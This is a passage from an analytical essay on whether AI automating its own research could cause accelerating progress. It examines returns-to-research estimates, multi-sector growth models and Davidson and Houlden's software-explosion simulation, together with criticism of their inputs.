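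None of these tests measures β, which would require equally good teams to start from an early and a late version of the same program. This is hard to do with AI agents. When METR started some agents from a NanoGPT record of November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 had already been trained on information about later records and wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements." METR left those runs out of its results. A private problem that no model had been trained on would avoid this.

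Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much of past software progress came from better data. Researchers could test this by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, in every combination. If most of the gains came from data, estimates that attribute all the gains to algorithm research are too high, and automating that research would achieve less than those estimates imply.

They also propose checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which bears directly on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. At least one algorithm has carried over. Muon, a method of updating a model's weights during training, came out of work on NanoGPT, where it cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used it for models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But people remember the ideas that carried over, so a proper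 test would also have to count those that didn't. The final check needs a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

### A 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have meanwhile used existing figures to estimate whether AI research is already on the increasing-returns branch. They follow the feedback loop once around and multiply three numbers:

- The return to research, r. They set it at one, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
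- The effect of efficiency on capability, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a doubling adds 4.5.
- The effect of capability on research effort, meaning the percentage by which one more ECI point raises effort. They have almost no direct evidence on this.

If r is one, growth accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort. Each doubling adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for growth to accelerate.

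To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, according to the system card (the developer's technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 48%. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the 16 points.

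The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Staff were estimating their own productivity and judging their own company's product. METR's survey of 349 technical workers found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Even if staff really were four times as productive, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also depends on compute.

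Still, 15% is no firmer than 9%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain in effort per ECI point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| Productivity gain is 2-fold | 4% | 15% |
| Productivity gain is 1.4-fold | 2% | 15% |
| 4-fold gain applies only to labour, a third of research | 3% | 15% |
| r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models | 9% | 8% |
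| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |

The tenfold rate is one of several that Cunningham and colleagues list for progress in AI software as a whole. Growth would already be accelerating in the last two rows. The calculation falls below the threshold mostly because r is set at one, and the published estimates of r range from below one to above it.

The 9% figure could be checked against laboratories' spending, without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. If a laboratory spends its budget efficiently, the gain in effort from one ECI point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that compares more capable AI with more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older studies. A gain of 9% a point would then require a share of 30% to 60%, and a gain of 15% would require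 50% to 100%. No laboratory has published its share. If the true share is well below 30%, either the fourfold gain is exaggerated or laboratories should be spending far more on running AI researchers than they do.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the later points may have had a larger effect than the early ones. Suppose productivity rose by only 20% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight. The average would still be 9%, but each of those later points would have raised effort by about 16%, which is at the threshold.

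Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. They argue that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Both points support a rise but don't show how large it is. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

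### What companies report about automation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up its own development. That seems right, but most of what companies have released measures how much AI they use rather than how much it speeds up development.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The published figure is consistent with a rise from 0.5% to 50%, which would have transformed how the company does research, or from 0.001% to 0.1%, which would hardly matter. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds the coding agents worth paying for. It also means that research inputs may now be growing faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham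 and colleagues assumed, in which case dividing one growth rate by another no longer gives r.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and speeding up one step shifts the delay to the next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint. If writing code once took 40% of an engineer's time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.5 times as fast. For the job to go four times as fast, coding would have had to take up 86% of it, unless AI also sped up the other parts.

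Measures like these can rise a long way while the returns to research stay the same. Suppose automation doubles a laboratory's research effort, which then stays at that level, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5. Software efficiency grows 52% faster at first. As the remaining ideas get harder to find, growth slows, returning to its old rate by the time efficiency has risen 2.3-fold. The laboratory remains permanently ahead of where it would have been, but r stays at 1.2 throughout.

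A high level of automation also does not show that the feedback loop is strong, because the loop's strength depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds. A laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code could gain little from a better model if human review limits how fast the work proceeds. A laboratory with far less automation could be past the 15% threshold if each new model takes over important tasks.

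More automation can be evidence of lower returns. If research effort had risen fourfold and λ were 0.6, discoveries should be arriving about 2.3 times as fast as they otherwise would. If software efficiency were not improving that much faster, either the fourfold figure would be wrong, λ would be lower than 0.6, or some other input would be holding research back. Checking this requires good estimates of software efficiency since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues say those estimates are uncertain because companies have released so little information about the compute they used to train recent models, and they have asked the companies to publish it.

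## Models that join hardware, software and the wider economy

Most published values of r describe one technology at a time. But better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more research on both. So a technology whose own returns are too low to sustain an acceleration might still accelerate in combination with the others. Davidson and colleagues built their 2026 growth model to find out when this happens.

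### Feedback between sectors

In that model, ideas get harder to find in every research sector. But progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together overcome the diminishing returns. Whether returns are increasing or decreasing therefore depends on the whole system, so measuring r in a single sector isn't enough to determine it.

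The total-elasticity test still works with several sectors if we arrange the elasticities in a matrix. Here is a made-up case with two.

| A 1% rise in | Raises discovery in sector one by | Raises discovery in sector two by |
|---|---|---|
| Sector one's technology | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Sector two's technology | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Alone, each sector would slow down, because its own elasticity is below one. If sector one's technology rises by 1% and sector two's by 0.85%, discovery in sector one rises by 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 1.05%. Discovery in sector two rises by 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.9%, which is also about 1.05 times the rise in its technology. Both growth rates go up because discovery rises by a larger percentage than technology in each sector.

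The number 1.05 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a mix of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged. The largest eigenvalue plays the same role as the total elasticity for a single technology, and growth accelerates when it exceeds one.

The next table varies the strength of the links and keeps the sectors' own elasticities at 0.8 and 0.7. Sector one starts with growth of 100% a year (continuously compounded), and sector two starts at whatever rate lets the two growth rates change in step.

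| Both cross-elasticities | Largest eigenvalue | Growth rate of sector one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | Halves in 25 years |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | Doubles in 10 years |
| 0.4 | 1.15 | Doubles in 3.5 years |

Two sectors that would each slow down alone accelerate together only if the product of their cross-elasticities exceeds the product of the amounts by which their own elasticities fall short of one. Those shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.3 here, so the product of the cross-elasticities must exceed 0.06. If either cross-elasticity is zero, the product is zero, however large the other is. For example, if better chips sped up software research but better software did nothing for chip research, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.8, and acceleration requires a value above 1.

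Economic feedback can also push the largest eigenvalue above 1. Suppose that, in the system with cross-elasticities of 0.2, a 1% rise in either technology raises output by 0.1%, research spending rises in proportion to output, and 1% more spending raises the rate of discovery by 0.6%. This adds 0.06 to all four elasticities and raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.96 to 1.07, even though research has become no easier in either sector.

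### Five percent automation and six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output and automated research labour become infinite by then.

It may seem odd that 5% could matter. Some values used earlier for software and chips show how it can. Suppose that AI does all software research, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, so that r is 0.8 and software's own elasticity is 0.85. In chips, λ is 1 and β is 0.2, and AI does 5% of the research. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in either technology gives 1% more AI labour, which requires laboratories to replace their chips at once. Then:

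- better chips raise software discovery by 0.6%;
- better software raises chip discovery by 0.05%;
- the chip sector's own elasticity is 1 − 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.85.

Neither software nor chips could have sustained an acceleration alone, but the combined system has increasing returns because the product of the cross-elasticities (0.03) exceeds the product of the shortfalls (0.0225). The system crosses the threshold when AI does 4% of chip research.

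However, this acceleration is very slow. If software initially grows at 100% a year, its growth rate takes 50 years to double. A singularity within six years requires much stronger feedback than the minimum needed for acceleration, so the result depends on the size of the elasticities, not only on whether they put the economy above the threshold.

The six-year figure is also conditional on full automation of software research and does not predict when that will happen. Like other dates of this kind, it marks the point where the equations stop being usable.

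Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The reasoning resembles the earlier example of a laboratory with some tasks left to people, where further automation could restore increasing returns. Chan and colleagues say this shows that an explosion is possible "in principle" despite the bottlenecks. That seems a fair reading, since the model gives a condition on the speed of automation and no one yet knows whether AI will meet it.

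### Tying automation to effective compute

In some forecasting models, the speed of automation depends on AI progress. Examples include Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) and Epoch AI's *GATE*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, summarises their approach in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Both models divide software and hardware research into many tasks, then forecast how much effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) must increase for AI to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them.

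The length of the transition depends on the size of this gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of a factor of 10,000 takes four years to cross. A factor of 100 takes two, which gives people half as long to supply scarce inputs. Since automation also speeds up the growth of effective compute, the last part of the gap should take less time than the first.

Both models turn research inputs into software efficiency with an equation like Jones's law. In *GATE*, the economy also invests in chips, factories and data centres, and in research on hardware and software. Growth in effective compute automates more work, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment. Expanding quickly costs extra, so a high return to research doesn't immediately produce a large stock of chips. Users can also add an input, such as land, that investment can't increase.

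An imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop makes the investment decisions to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Real companies know less and can't capture all the benefits of their research, so they would probably invest less. Epoch AI offers optional settings for both problems.

GATE leaves out productivity improvements unrelated to AI, so it can't show how research in fields such as medicine or materials would add to growth. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, built their model around such links between sectors. GATE also reduces progress in algorithms to a single number that doesn't depend on the scale of training. If most past gains did depend on scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, a GATE simulation in which compute stops growing would overstate the software progress still possible.

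The AI Futures Project's model breaks software research into smaller parts. It treats coding as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with a default elasticity of substitution (σ) of one third. If the tasks are equally important and people still do 10% of them, unlimited AI labour can raise coding output to only about 32 times what people could produce alone. The model also takes the square root of coding labour to allow for duplication, so a hundredfold increase counts as tenfold.

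The model then combines coding with experimental compute, using a σ of about 0.87. At that value, the compute bottleneck tightens slowly. The ratio of coding's share to compute's share halves only after coding labour rises roughly 7,700-fold while compute stays fixed. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to try, is a separate input. The model gives researchers at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the median researcher's taste.

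This approach is more informative than using a single r for labour, because returns can change as coding, compute or taste becomes the main constraint. It also requires more numbers that nobody has measured well. One reader asked what data the model's β was based on, and why past rates of diminishing returns should still hold when AI helps with the research.

### Projecting with constant returns

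Chan and colleagues offer the simplest projection, in which r is constant. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. They assume that AI does all the research and that neither compute nor data limits it.

Each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling in the model takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly training efficiency doubles. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. At that point progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

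With these numbers, the projection's equation makes software efficiency infinite after about 19 months, which is impossible, so the equation must fail by then. The projection ends only two months earlier.

The λ of 1.40 is also a problem because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries arrive 2.6 times as fast, which makes no allowance for duplicated work. The table keeps r the same and lowers λ.

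| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 72 months |

The claim that progress would accelerate depends on r, but the estimate of "within about 1.5 years" depends at least as much on λ, for which there is weaker evidence.

The projection may also be too slow because it starts from today's pace and has no jump when AI takes over the research. Yet Chan and colleagues estimate in the same work that OpenAI's computing could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They divide the ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) that the company could generate each day by the number a model uses to do a day of a researcher's work. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing to run than today's systems. Even a workforce at the low end of that range should raise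 the pace at once, unless duplicated work or a shortage of compute cancelled nearly all of the gain.

Chan and colleagues make the tenfold figure conditional on r staying at these levels, and note that r must eventually fall below one. How soon it falls can change the result even within their nine doublings.

### Letting the returns fall

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought includes such a fall. In their scenario, AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays fixed, and software progress continues until it reaches a limit.

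In this model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles, with the amount set so that r reaches zero at the limit. Halfway to the limit, measured in doublings, r has fallen by half. Acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the limit if r starts at 1.2, and a little over halfway if it starts at 2.4.

Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Here p is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research labour rises by 1%, and r is the current value for labour alone. The simulation draws all the inputs at random from these ranges.

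| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress when AI takes over | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible improvement in training efficiency | 10⁶-fold | 10¹¹-fold | 10¹⁶-fold |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median p is a λ of 0.6 multiplied by labour's share of research, which is assumed to be one half. That share stays constant in the simulation because σ is one. With σ at 0.83, the 900-fold rise in labour would cut that share from a half to about a fifth, and r would fall in proportion before the acceleration began.

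Davidson and Houlden drew on several sources to estimate the immediate speed-up in software progress. In a survey from another paper, five AI researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up when they were asked directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about separate sources of speed. A simple economic formula gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

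The starting r also comes from several adjustments. Davidson and Houlden begin with 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, and double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run, then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 to allow for discoveries that only growing hardware made possible. Finally, they apply their rule for falling returns to the progress they expect before AI takes over, which brings r to 1.2. Most of these steps are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of one.

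### How far software is from its limits

The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, and that a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. The AI would then be about 10,000 times less efficient, and they widen this to a range of 100 to a million times.

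They then ask how much more efficient than a person a learner could be:

| Possible source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the number of connections in the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
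| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between learners | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gives a range from about 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper end seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10¹⁰. Including the gap between AI and human learning gives a final range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶.

The first row has the widest range. It comes from taking a rule for training language models, roughly 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number in the model, and applying it to the connections in a brain. By that rule, a brain gets far too little data, because nobody lives long enough to collect what it would need. But the rule was found for one kind of neural network, and the best ratio of data to connections may be completely different for a brain.

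Davidson and Houlden themselves give one reason for doubt. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 had improved a hundredfold in three years, and it found no examples of much larger gains. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because getting more capability out of a large amount of compute differs from reducing the compute needed for an old capability, and could have more room to improve. Davidson accepted this point when a reader raised it.

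### The resulting probabilities

| AI progress at recent rates | Achieved within one year | Achieved within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The years here are years of overall AI progress, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software and half to compute. Three years' worth of overall progress corresponds to about a thousandfold rise in effective compute. With compute fixed, it requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

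In practice, compute would probably keep growing, which would speed up progress. Davidson thinks tripling compute would make progress two to three times as fast but prolong the explosion much less, because progress soon slows once r is below one. Ten years of progress might therefore take six months instead of twelve, with only about one more year of progress in the following six months.

A significant weakness of the simulation is that it counts data as part of software. Much past progress came from training on text that was already on the internet, which researchers can't discover a second time. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text is on track to be too small after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Automated researchers could create training problems and gather new data, perhaps better suited to teaching the skills that models lack. But a return estimated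 while laboratories were using existing text may not apply when they have to produce their own data.

### Which assumptions matter most

We can see how much each input matters by changing one at a time in Forethought's equations. With every input at its median, software advances enough in its fastest 12 months to provide about 4.4 years of overall progress. (This counts eight doublings of software as one year of overall progress, which follows from a recent doubling time of three months and software's half share.)

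| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting r | 0.9 years | 11 years |
| Immediate speed-up | 1.3 years | 6.5 years |
| Distance to the limits | 3.3 years | 5.1 years |
| p | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |

The starting value of r affects the result most over these ranges. When r starts at its high value, software reaches its limit within the year, so the result can't rise further unless the limit is farther away.

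In the median case, most of the gain comes from the immediate eightfold speed-up. Progress then accelerates by only about 30% before falling returns start to slow it. A forecast of several years' progress in one year therefore requires little acceleration from increasing returns. A large, sudden rise in research labour is enough if progress doesn't slow too quickly afterwards.

The assumption about how returns fall can matter as much as r itself. If r stayed at 1.2 throughout, software would reach its limit in under eleven months, giving 11 years of progress instead of 4.4. If r fell twice as fast as Davidson and Houlden assume, the best year would bring about 3.1 years of progress.

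They say their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen far from the limit because further progress needs enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. Ryan Greenblatt leans towards the second possibility. He thinks there is a good chance that returns fall much more sharply as the limit gets closer, based partly on his understanding of semiconductors. Davidson replied that semiconductors are a hard case because nobody knows how far chips are from their limits, but he guessed that Greenblatt would be right if the limit is Landauer's.

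Greenblatt's view makes a long acceleration more likely, because if r falls more sharply near the limit, it falls more gently before it. Suppose r starts at 1.7 and software can improve by a factor of 10¹⁰. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, r falls below one after a gain of about 10⁴. If r instead fell with the square of the distance covered, it would stay above one until a gain of about 10⁶.

Ord's formula for a ceiling makes the difference even larger. In the earlier example, with a limit a million times the starting level, growth accelerated for nearly 17 doublings. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, it accelerates for just over three from the same starting r of 1.2. Measuring current returns could not distinguish the two, because both start at the same value.

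The choice of rule also affects projections made with a constant r. If Chan and colleagues' r instead fell in a straight line as software efficiency approached a limit of 10¹¹ times today's level, progress would peak at about 4.6 times its current pace.

The speed of automation is harder to rank because it affects the other inputs. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden replace the sudden takeover with a speed-up that builds over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, but they also raise the median r to 1.7 and move the limit farther away, since the simulation now starts with less advanced software. Davidson says gradual automation would slow the explosion if the other inputs stayed the same, because weaker systems would use up the easy discoveries first. In the model with several sectors, faster automation can determine whether growth explodes at all,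 since it can offset bottlenecks that Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds constant.

### Precise results from crude inputs

One critic of Davidson and Houlden's work objected that its presentation was more formal than the evidence justified. For example, the estimated gain from fundamentally better learning algorithms is 3 to 30 times, but the critic saw no argument that ruled out 300 or three million. The equations and thousands of simulated outcomes might lead readers to think the evidence constrained the forecast much more than it did.

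Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper is about estimating the inputs from several angles. He agreed that the figure for better algorithms was especially ungrounded. He had asked people with relevant knowledge for their guesses and had others review them. He also accepted that the uncertainty about the limits was much wider than the range in the simulation, and he removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast.

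He still defended the calculation because it helped him understand the consequences of his guesses and let other people substitute their own. He also thought the work contained some real evidence, such as the signs that r might already be below one, which would make any explosion short, and the rough comparison between AI training and human learning.

The objection is strongest against the probabilities. When Davidson raised the upper bound on improvement beyond human learning from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress barely changed. The 18% therefore partly reflects the decision to lower a sum of guesses that looked too high. The objection is weaker against conditional findings, such as how much longer an acceleration lasts if returns fall only near the limit, because these follow from the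 equations whatever values turn out to be right.
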